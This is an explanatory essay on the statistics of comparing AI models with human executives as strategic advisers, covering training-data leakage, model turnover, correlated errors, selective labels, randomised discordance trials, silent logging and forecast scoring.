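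A common check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treats a drop as evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions that none of them could have seen answered. The check still flagged four of them, because models legitimately know more about the months just before their cutoff than about later ones. With stricter methods, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five models that the simple comparison had flagged. The stricter tests would miss small amounts of leakage, but they show that a drop in scores doesn't prove it.

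Registering predictions before the outcomes exist is the strongest protection, and Csaszar and colleagues did this in the Kickstarter tournament. Registering only the method is weaker. Dehkordi and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and locked away the share prices for January to July 2026, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to fit the results. But all their models were released after July, and some may have been trained on text about those months. In October the researchers registered a further test on news published after the models' release. Such tests are slow. If an acquisition takes five years to judge, a prediction registered today can't be checked until 2031.

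### Models that retire before the results arrive

By 2031 nobody will be using today's models. The table gives the lifespans of four models from studies discussed earlier, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI:

| Model | Date of version | Withdrawal | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
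| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |

Some models last longer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to run for 29 months, until January 2027, but even that is short compared with the time it takes to judge a market entry. Research also dates quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the four models that beat the business students in the battery simulation, and Anthropic withdrew it three months after Allen and McDonald published their results.

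Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies, and has committed to preserving the models long term. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone who has a copy can keep testing it.

How much an old version's record tells us about its successor depends on how much versions usually differ. Suppose an old version is right 70% of the time, and the success rate typically moves up or down by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) with each new version. Even perfect knowledge of the old version then leaves an uncertainty of 5 points about the new one. Testing the new version directly gives the same precision after

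0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² = 84 decisions.

Even an endless record for the old version therefore tells us only as much about the new version as 84 of the new version's own decisions would. If versions typically differed by only 2 points, the old record would be equivalent to 525 decisions. Developers could estimate the typical change from earlier pairs of versions, but they shouldn't assume that a new version is always better, since some newer models did worse in the battery simulation.

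OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching. This can be informative even when nobody knows the right answers. If two versions make the same recommendation on 190 of 200 briefs, their success rates on those briefs can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. The versions might still disagree about an unusual crisis unlike any of the 200. A firm also has to make the comparison while both models are available, and Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it withdraws a public model.

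A board wouldn't trust a new chief executive just because the last one did well. It can follow one person's record for 20 years, though, and that person usually changes more slowly than models do from one version to the next. A single version of a model doesn't change, but its advice may change if the firm alters the model's instructions or tools.

### A hundred decisions that count as nine

A long record is also less informative if the same mistake affects many of the decisions in it. Suppose a model's advice on every acquisition, factory and loan depends on interest rates staying low. An unexpected rate rise can then make dozens of its recommendations wrong at once.

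The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. If the errors in *n* decisions all vary by the same amount and each pair correlates at *r*, it is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r].

For 100 decisions with a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number of independent decisions is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about nine. If 60 of the 100 succeeded, the 95% range for the true success rate would be about 28% to 92%, compared with about 50% to 70% if all 100 were independent.

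More decisions of the same kind hardly help:

| Correlation between errors | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, so at a correlation of 0.1 a million decisions count as fewer than ten independent ones. The value of *r* for strategic advice is unknown. The same limit applies to people, because an executive with a favourite theory about Asia will repeat its errors throughout a career. But the executive's theory affects one firm at a time, while a model's assumption can affect thousands of firms in the same week.

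### When everyone asks the same adviser

The formula also shows how much a second opinion is worth. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model correlated at 0.68, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Consulting different companies' models may not help much more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, so the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, three people would count as 2.1.

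The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, because chance in the outcomes of yes-or-no events affects any two forecasters' errors in the same way. If two people forecast a hundred coin flips and both say 50% every time, their errors have a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. The range for people also comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that a measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare.

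*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of shared luck by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, though people would probably exceed that too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A board that consults the three best models may therefore get less diverse advice than one that consults three mediocre models.

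Shared errors matter most when many firms act on them. Suppose ten firms each follow advice that is right 90% of the time. On average, one firm goes wrong, whether the firms use independent advisers or the same model. With independent advisers, the chance that five or more go wrong together is about 0.2%. If all ten follow the same model on the same question, there is a 10% chance that they all go wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that a shared rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off overall.

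A firm may even do better with a less accurate adviser. Suppose two furniture makers each pick a country to enter, and one country is right. A firm that picks it alone earns the whole profit, and two that pick it share the profit equally. The rival uses a model that is right 70% of the time. If the first firm uses the same model, it expects 0.7 × ½ = 35% of the profit. An independent adviser who is right only 60% of the time gives it

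0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × ½ = 39%.

Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Raghavan that reaches a similar conclusion about choosing a different model from one's competitors.

In a conflict, two governments might consult the same model. If its answers tend to favour whoever is asking, each side could get an estimate that it has a 60% chance of winning, although the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. Both might then choose to fight. But sharing a model could also help, because each government could use it to predict what the other would do. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in Payne's nuclear crises, neither side used nuclear weapons, though that was only one game.

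Rival firms already take advice from the same consultancies, and their managers attend the same business schools. People also share biases with the models. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to err in the same subject areas as the models Spiro tested, although he compared only five areas. He found no clear evidence that ChatGPT's launch moved these forecasters towards the models' views. But his study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these experienced forecasters are less likely than most people to copy a machine.

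### Rivals adapt, and failures go unpublished

Even an accurate track record can stop applying once opponents learn what the adviser tends to recommend. If a firm relies on a public model, a rival can give that model the same brief a hundred times to see what the firm is likely to do, which it can't do with the firm's chief strategist. If the model usually recommends retreating from a price war, the rival has a reason to start one. An enemy's military staff could search for troop movements that lead a model to recommend withdrawal. People are predictable too, and generals have long studied their opponents, but they could never test their plans on an exact copy of an opposing commander.

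In stock markets, a forecasting advantage can disappear quickly. In the study by Dehkordi and colleagues, the commercial models' readings of company news were weakly related to overnight share price moves, but not to moves after the market opened. By the time an investor could buy at the opening price, it already reflected the news. Investors reacted quickly to news long before LLMs existed, so this result doesn't show that they had adapted to the models. The researchers also cite a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff, which found that methods for predicting share returns worked less well after they were published. Rivals take longer to copy a new factory than a trade, so strategic advice may keep its value for longer. Csaszar and colleagues nevertheless think good forecasts may eventually become a commodity, leaving firms to compete through their private data and the way they frame problems.

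Published records also leave out most of the failures. If a developer tries 20 worthless forecasting methods, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Dehkordi and colleagues limited this problem by logging every variant they tried. The correlation between their model's forecasts and daily share price moves fell from 0.065 in the last validation quarter to 0.020 in the sealed test. Based on their published statistics, luck alone would produce a change this large only about 4% of the time. Trading rules that had looked extraordinarily profitable on the earlier data also failed.

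Recklessness can win forecasting contests, just as it can win contests between firms. Suppose the answers to ten questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster who says 50% on each gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is twice as bad, but gives the forecaster a 50% chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the leading model in a large field may have won through such overconfidence.

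Executives and consultants publicise their successes too, and the unlucky ones go unnoticed. A machine's track record could be more complete, because software can log every attempt automatically, while nobody can reconstruct all the strategies a chief executive considered over a career.

### What researchers can do only with machines

Machines are also much easier to test than people. No investor in the Kickstarter tournament could have judged every pair of projects twice, as the models did, without remembering the first answers. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but not whether it is right, since a hundred answers about one acquisition can be checked against only one outcome. Exact reruns are becoming harder. Anthropic's newer models no longer have the setting that controls how random their answers are.

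Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, but should spread them over time. By the formula above, 500 decisions from one period with an error correlation of 0.1 count as about ten independent ones. The same number spread evenly over five unrelated periods would count as about 46. Paleka and colleagues also recommend several separate test periods, so that no single election or pandemic dominates the result.

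The most useful advantage may be that researchers can change one fact and ask again. In the earlier example of the furniture maker, opening Polish shops was better than licensing the brand only if strong demand was more than 50% likely. Researchers could give a model that brief with probabilities of 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%, and check that it recommends opening shops only at 55% and 70%. They could also change the chief executive's name, which should make no difference. These tests need no real outcomes, so researchers don't have to wait five years for results, although, as with simulations, they learn more when a model fails than when it passes.

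A director who read four versions of the same brief would notice what had changed. Researchers can give each version to different directors, but then they need many directors to separate the effect of the change from differences between people. With machines, they can even create near-identical models to compare. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same articles, but included the outcomes of the events in only one copy's articles. The difference in the copies' scores therefore directly measured the effect of leakage, which is exposure to the outcomes during training.

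Repeatable tests also reduce the problem of model turnover, because a firm can keep a set of cases and run each new version through it within days. But once the outcomes of those cases are public, later models will have been trained on them, so the firm has to keep adding decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

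## How could the two be compared fairly on real decisions?

Suppose a furniture group makes ten large decisions a year, such as buying a chain or closing a factory, and wants to know whether its chief executive or an AI system makes them better. Both could write down a recommendation for each decision. Whenever they disagreed, the group would follow one recommendation and see how it turned out, but it would never learn how the other would have turned out. A fair test has to work around this missing information with very few cases.

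### Results that only one choice reveals

Courts face the same problem with bail. When a judge jails an arrested person until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which results anyone can see.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges in New York City with an algorithm trained on past cases. They couldn't simply check the algorithm's advice against the court records, because the records don't show what the jailed people would have done if released. The judges may also have jailed people for unrecorded reasons, such as how the defendants behaved in court. A firm's records have the same gaps. If a chief executive walks away from sellers who seem evasive, the firm has results only for deals with other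 sellers, and a machine trained on those results will overestimate how well deals with the evasive ones would have turned out.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by comparing judges who receive similar cases, more or less by chance, but differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm selects the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed as well. The remaining 80 were all released, so the researchers know what they did and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. In a citywide simulation, the algorithm cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The furniture group can't use this method because it has only one chief executive.

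A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly either shown or not shown the recommendation of a simple risk score. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. Among the cases where the judge did not see it, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284, or 30%. In 195 of these the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, so the result could be observed. In the other 89 the judge demanded bail, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The researchers therefore worked out the best and worst results the score could have had on its own. Across that range, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's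 decisions did. This was also true of Llama 3, an LLM they tested in the same way.

Part of that difference may come from the score's strictness, since it recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases and the judge demanded it in 25.2%. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, held the share of people in jail constant. The furniture group should likewise give both advisers the same budget, because a machine that approves twice as many acquisitions will approve more bad ones, even if it is just as good at telling good from bad.

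The group can calculate the same kind of range. Suppose that after ten years it has 30 disagreements. In 20 of them it followed the chief executive and bought a company that the machine had advised against, and 12 of those purchases lost money. In the other ten it didn't buy, so there is no result. The machine was then right in at least 12 of the 30 cases (40%) and at most 22 (73%), which doesn't show who is better. If 16 of the 20 purchases had lost money, the range would be 53% to 87%, and the machine would be ahead whatever the missing results were, though luck could still explain a small lead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) confirms that a range may be the best available answer when the decision-maker has information that isn't in the records.

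### Drawing lots between two acceptable plans

The group can fill some of the gaps by choosing between conflicting recommendations at random. The chief executive and the machine each submit a sealed recommendation. If they agree, the group goes ahead. If they disagree, the board checks that it could accept either plan, and then somebody outside the decision draws lots. The draw has to be binding, because a board that could overrule it would again be choosing which plans get tested.

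Doctors have used this design to compare two ways of deciding who needs chemotherapy. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reports a trial in which 6,693 women had their risk assessed by standard clinical criteria and by a genetic test. Women with a high risk on both received chemotherapy, and women with a low risk on both did not. When the two disagreed, the doctors followed one chosen at random.

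Drawing lots only when two methods disagree saves effort, because when they recommend the same treatment, the result can't show which is better. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* calls this design a "randomised discordance trial" and gives an example in which it was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial.

Even so, the cancer trial was too small to settle whether chemotherapy helped the 1,550 women with high clinical but low genetic risk. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* estimates that chemotherapy raised the share who survived five years without the cancer spreading to distant organs by about 1.5 percentage points, from 94.7%. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 3,000 women in each group. The difference between two business plans may be much larger. But at a 30% disagreement rate, the furniture group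 has only three disagreements a year, and in some of them the board will find one of the plans unacceptable.

People can also spoil the comparison if they know about the draw. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that medical staff who know that two tests disagreed may treat the patient differently. Managers who know that a lottery picked the machine's plan over their boss's may carry it out half-heartedly. The group should therefore tell as few people as possible whose plan it is following.

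Drawing lots between two good plans costs less than it seems. If the board thinks one plan is worth $2 million more than the other, an even draw costs $1 million on average, and a draw that gives the plan it prefers an 80% chance costs $400,000. But a government facing a military threat could not accept a lottery, however much money it saved, so armed forces will have to rely on the methods described below.

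### Correcting for uneven odds

Uneven draws are cheaper, but they distort a simple average. The board will give the machine's plan good odds in easy cases and poor odds in cases where it has doubts, so most of the machine's visible results will come from the easy cases. Here is an invented set of eight disagreements:

| | Chance of drawing the machine's plan | Profits where the machine's plan was drawn | Profits where the executive's plan was drawn |
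|---|---|---|---|
| Four close calls | 50% | $10 million, $14 million | $8 million, $12 million |
| Four cases where the board had doubts | 25% | $2 million | $3 million, $5 million, $7 million |

The machine's three plans earned an average of $8.7 million and the executive's five earned $7 million. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the odds by dividing each result by the chance that the draw would pick that plan. The estimated average profit from always following one adviser is

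(1 ÷ n) × Σ (result ÷ chance of drawing that plan),

where *n* is the number of disagreements and the sum covers those in which the draw picked that adviser's plan. For the machine this gives

(10 ÷ 0.5 + 14 ÷ 0.5 + 2 ÷ 0.25) ÷ 8 = $7 million,

and for the executive

(8 ÷ 0.5 + 12 ÷ 0.5 + 3 ÷ 0.75 + 5 ÷ 0.75 + 7 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 8 = $7.5 million.

The executive is now ahead. The machine's result of $2 million counts four times, because it stands for all four of the doubtful cases.

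That is also the method's weakness, because a single deal decides the comparison. If that one plan had earned $10 million instead of $2 million, the estimate for the machine would have been $11 million. And if the board never gives the machine's plan any chance of being chosen in a certain kind of case, there are no results to weight for those cases.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from a computer science conference that had assigned 3,145 reviewers to 8,450 papers partly at random to stop reviewers from arranging to approve their friends' work. The researchers used this randomness to estimate how good the reviews would have been under other ways of matching reviewers to papers. They found that the randomness had lowered review quality only slightly. For reviewer-paper pairs that had no chance of being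 assigned, they could only calculate a range of possible review quality.

With few cases, a board that favours whichever adviser did better in the last few draws could learn very little about the other. This happened in a medical trial in Michigan in the 1980s, which tested a machine that adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. The trial's rule shifted the odds towards whichever treatment was doing better. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) recounts that only one of 12 infants received the conventional treatment, so the trial revealed very little about how many would have survived with it.

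Weighting also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the result of another. This is reasonable for most conference papers but doubtful for strategic decisions. For example, buying a Polish chain changes how much a company would earn from opening shops in Poland.

### What pairing saves

Giving both advisers the same cases reduces the number of decisions the group needs, because the test can concentrate on the disagreements. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. If the advisers are equally good, *p* is 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of disagreements needed is

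(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √[p × (1 − p)])² ÷ (p − 0.5)².

If the machine is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, this comes to about 68. When the two disagree on 30% of decisions, as the judge and the risk score did, the group needs 68 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 227 decisions:

| Machine right in | Disagreements needed | Decisions needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of disagreements | 194 | 647 | 65 |
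| Two-thirds | 68 | 227 | 23 |
| 75% | 29 | 97 | 10 |
| 80% | 19 | 63 | 6 |

If the machine is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, it is right 10 percentage points more often than the human over all decisions. The group would need about 385 decisions from each adviser to detect the same gap from two separate records.

The group won't know the disagreement rate in advance, but it can count disagreements during the first year without looking at who was right. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses such a count to correct the planned size of a medical trial while it is running.

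The calculation assumes that it will eventually be clear which adviser was right in every disagreement. That works for forecasts, where the event either happens or doesn't. It often fails for real choices, because the group doesn't see how a purchase it rejected would have turned out. If only two-thirds of the disagreements could be settled, the number of decisions needed would rise from 227 to 340, or 34 years' worth. Those that could be settled would also mostly be purchases that the executive favoured and the machine advised against, and the machine might be better or worse at judging those than the rest.

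Final results alone will therefore not show which adviser is better within one chief executive's tenure, unless the gap between them is large. The group needs more evidence from each decision.

### Logging the machine's advice in silence

The easiest step is to ask the machine for advice on every large decision without showing the advice to anyone. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The AI system makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, while the doctors treat them as usual without seeing the predictions.

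*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The developers measured accuracy as how often the model gave a higher risk score to a random infant with an obstruction than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was 0.90 on old data but 0.50 on new patients. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the hospital had changed its image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of new patients. Without the silent phase, doctors might have relied on a model that did no better than guessing.

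For the furniture group, the log should contain the full brief, the exact version of the model, its recommendation, and the probability it gives each option of succeeding. The chief executive should write down her own recommendation on the same day, before discussing it with the board, since otherwise the test would compare the machine with a committee. Someone not involved in the decision should hold both records. Making the entries before the results are known also protects against leakage. The log should include proposals the group rejected early, or it will cover only decisions the executive already found interesting.

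*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials, and firms are unlikely to be ahead of hospitals. A silent log also can't show what would have happened if the machine's choices had been followed, since the group still carries out only the executive's. But it puts nothing at risk, so an army could use it during a real crisis.

### Scoring forecasts along the way

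The profit from a new market may take five years to become clear, but many of the events that lead to it happen sooner. Before each decision, both advisers can give the probability that particular events will happen by a set date. If the group is considering opening shops in Poland, these might include a Polish rival cutting its prices within a year, or sales per shop reaching a certain level by the second Christmas. *AI as an intervention* recommends something similar for silent trials in hospitals, which can measure an early result that correlates with the one that matters.

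With eight such forecasts per decision, the group collects 80 a year from each adviser. They aren't independent, because a recession would upset several forecasts about the same shops. If the errors within one decision correlate at 0.3, the eight count as

8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6

independent forecasts, so a year's forecasts count as about 26. Suppose the two advisers' Brier scores differ by 0.04 on average and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. The group then needs about

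7.84 × 0.15² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 110

independent forecasts, or just over four years. If the average difference is only 0.02, it needs 17 years.

Someone other than the two advisers should write the questions, because an adviser who sets easy targets can look better than one who has the same opinion but sets harder targets. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent research papers, proposed small follow-up experiments, and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they chose themselves. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers agreed that all four results supported it. The three proposals with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8.

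The events should also be ones that neither adviser can influence. A chief executive who has predicted that the first shop will open by June can make sure that it does, even if it would be wiser to wait, so a correct prediction wouldn't be good evidence of forecasting skill. Predictions about events such as a rival's prices can also be scored even if the group stays out of Poland.

An adviser who makes good early forecasts may still make poor decisions. For example, an adviser could predict next year's sales very well but misjudge whether the market will still exist in ten years. The group can check whether better early forecasters also make better decisions only once enough final results have arrived, so for several years it has to assume that they do.

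Kanke's experiment also avoided the missing counterfactual, because a separate AI agent tried to carry out every proposal, including those the models had ranked last. A model's first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment the auditors valued most, but it wasn't measurably better than the first experiment the model had written down. Running only the first choices would not have revealed this. The auditors were AI models too, so human scientists might have valued the experiments differently.

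A company can sometimes try several options on a small scale, even though it can't enter every country it considers. The furniture group could open one temporary shop in Poland and license a few designs to a Polish chain in the same year. The group would then see how customers react to each, but not how rivals would react to 50 shops.

### Rating the reasoning before the result

Reviewers can assess both recommendations as soon as they are made, including the one the group rejects. To avoid outcome bias, they should finish before any results arrive. An editor should put both recommendations into the same format, or the reviewers will recognise the machine by its style.

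One reviewer isn't enough, since experts often disagree about which advice is better. If single ratings correlate at 0.25, as the venture capitalists' ratings of start-up plans did, the average ratings of two separate panels of five would correlate at

5 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.63,

and those of two panels of ten at 0.77. Choosing the cases can also raise agreement. For TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals, Anthropic looked for cases where experienced researchers agreed, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its verdicts 77% of the time. This makes for a cleaner test, but the furniture group can't do the same. The decisions on which experts disagree are probably the ones where it most needs to know whose judgement is better.

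Even a large panel can share a bias, so forecasts should count for more than ratings when the two conflict. Ratings are mainly useful for finding out why an adviser does badly, for example because it keeps overlooking how a rival will respond.

### The same hands for both plans

A good plan can fail because of poor execution. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) kept execution out of its comparison of how well people and AI models choose experiments in AI research. In each of eight tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming and reported the results, without being told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

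The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours in total. If the best expert reached a score after 20 hours of computing and a model reached it after 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

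Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks, one of which the model refused to do. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage by setting its typical run against the best human attempt. But it may also have favoured the model, because a Claude model may follow instructions more easily when another Claude model has written them.

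The result is good evidence about choosing experiments when feedback comes within hours and everyone knows the scoring rule, but strategic decisions rarely meet either condition. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule in four tasks, the efficiency of two other Claude models fell by about half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to luck. No experts tried this version, so their efficiency might have fallen just as much.

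The furniture group can copy the design by having one team carry out whichever plan wins, without telling the team whose plan it is. This will work less well than it did with a software agent, because managers talk to the chief executive every week and will often guess which plan is hers. She can also adjust her plan while it is under way, whereas the machine's plan stays the same unless somebody consults the machine again. The group should therefore ask the machine for an update whenever she updates her own plan.

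### Which human, with what information?

Researchers are often vague about the people they compare machines with. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. A firm should record the same details for its own test.

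The right baseline depends on what the group will do with the result. If it is considering following the machine instead of its chief executive, the baseline is that executive with her usual staff and no AI. Comparing the machine with a panel of outside stars wouldn't show whether it decides better than she does. Taking the best of several people's attempts also raises the standard, since the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above a typical one, and some of that is luck.

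Most leaders will want to know whether to use the machine as an adviser, so the comparison should also include decisions the executive makes with its advice. She could seal her own recommendation, read the machine's, and then write a second one. But after she has seen the machine's advice a few times, it may change how she thinks even when she works alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines trials that measure these effects by starting and stopping the advice at different times for different people. When there are few decision-makers, it suggests a simpler comparison in which some always receive advice and others never do. Even that is impossible with one chief executive, so the group should finish the silent phase before letting her see any of the advice.

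Equal information is hard to arrange, because the executive knows things that aren't in the brief. The group can measure how much this affects the machine's answers. Once the executive has sealed her recommendation, she dictates whatever else influenced her, such as a rumour about a rival's founder. The machine then answers again with this information added. If its second answers are clearly better than its first, its weakness was a lack of information, which is much easier to fix than poor judgement. This works only for information she can put into words, and she may more readily remember what supports her choice.

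Whether both spend the same amount of time matters less. The machine takes minutes and the executive takes weeks, but either costs little relative to a $50 million decision. In TasteVal, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. It makes more sense to give both the same deadline and let them use the time as they like. The machine should also be allowed to ask for missing figures, as any executive would.

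### Agreeing on the price of a disaster

The group also has to decide in advance how much worse a bankruptcy is than an ordinary failure, because the result can depend on that choice. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the risk score if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Below that ratio, the data couldn't show which was better.

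Suppose the machine is right in 70% of decisions and the executive in 65%, and being right is worth $20 million more than being wrong. The machine is then worth $1 million more per decision. But suppose that 2% of its recommendations lead to a disaster, compared with 1% of hers. The extra percentage point cancels the advantage if a disaster costs an additional

$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million.

A large company might survive many such losses, while a smaller one would not survive the first. If the owners decide how heavily to count such a loss only after they have seen the results, they can make either adviser come out ahead.

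No firm makes enough decisions to measure disaster rates this low. Instead, the group can write test cases that contain a hidden danger, for example a loan that the bank can recall if sales fall, and count how often each adviser notices it. The group can also exclude from the lottery any plan that an independent assessor thinks could bankrupt the company. This makes the test safer, but it removes both advisers' boldest plans, which provide some of the evidence about who is reckless.

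### What the test would leave open

After five years, the group would have 50 pairs of recommendations, about 15 disagreements and 400 dated forecasts from each adviser. It could probably tell which adviser forecasts better if the gap is fairly large. It would have only weak evidence about whose recommendations earn more, because many final results would still be missing and a single boom or recession might have affected most of the others.

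The group would probably be using a different model by then. Its findings might not apply to another company either, or even to its own next chief executive. A hundred firms that ran the same test and pooled their logs would collect 1,000 decisions a year and learn far more. They would have to reveal some of their plans to whoever kept the logs, and the pool would work only if they also reported the cases that embarrassed them.

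A silent test also can't show what would happen if the machine were in charge. Rivals might learn to predict it, and managers might withhold bad news that they would have told a person. To find out, somebody would have to give the machine authority over real decisions, perhaps starting with small ones.

The hardest thing to test is the choice of what to decide. Every case in the log begins with a question somebody in the group thought worth asking. If the furniture maker's real problem is its dated designs, neither adviser would lose a point for failing to mention them in a test about Polish shops. The group could ask both advisers each year what it should be deciding, and keep the answers. But it could score only the suggestions it took up, because it would not see the results of the others.
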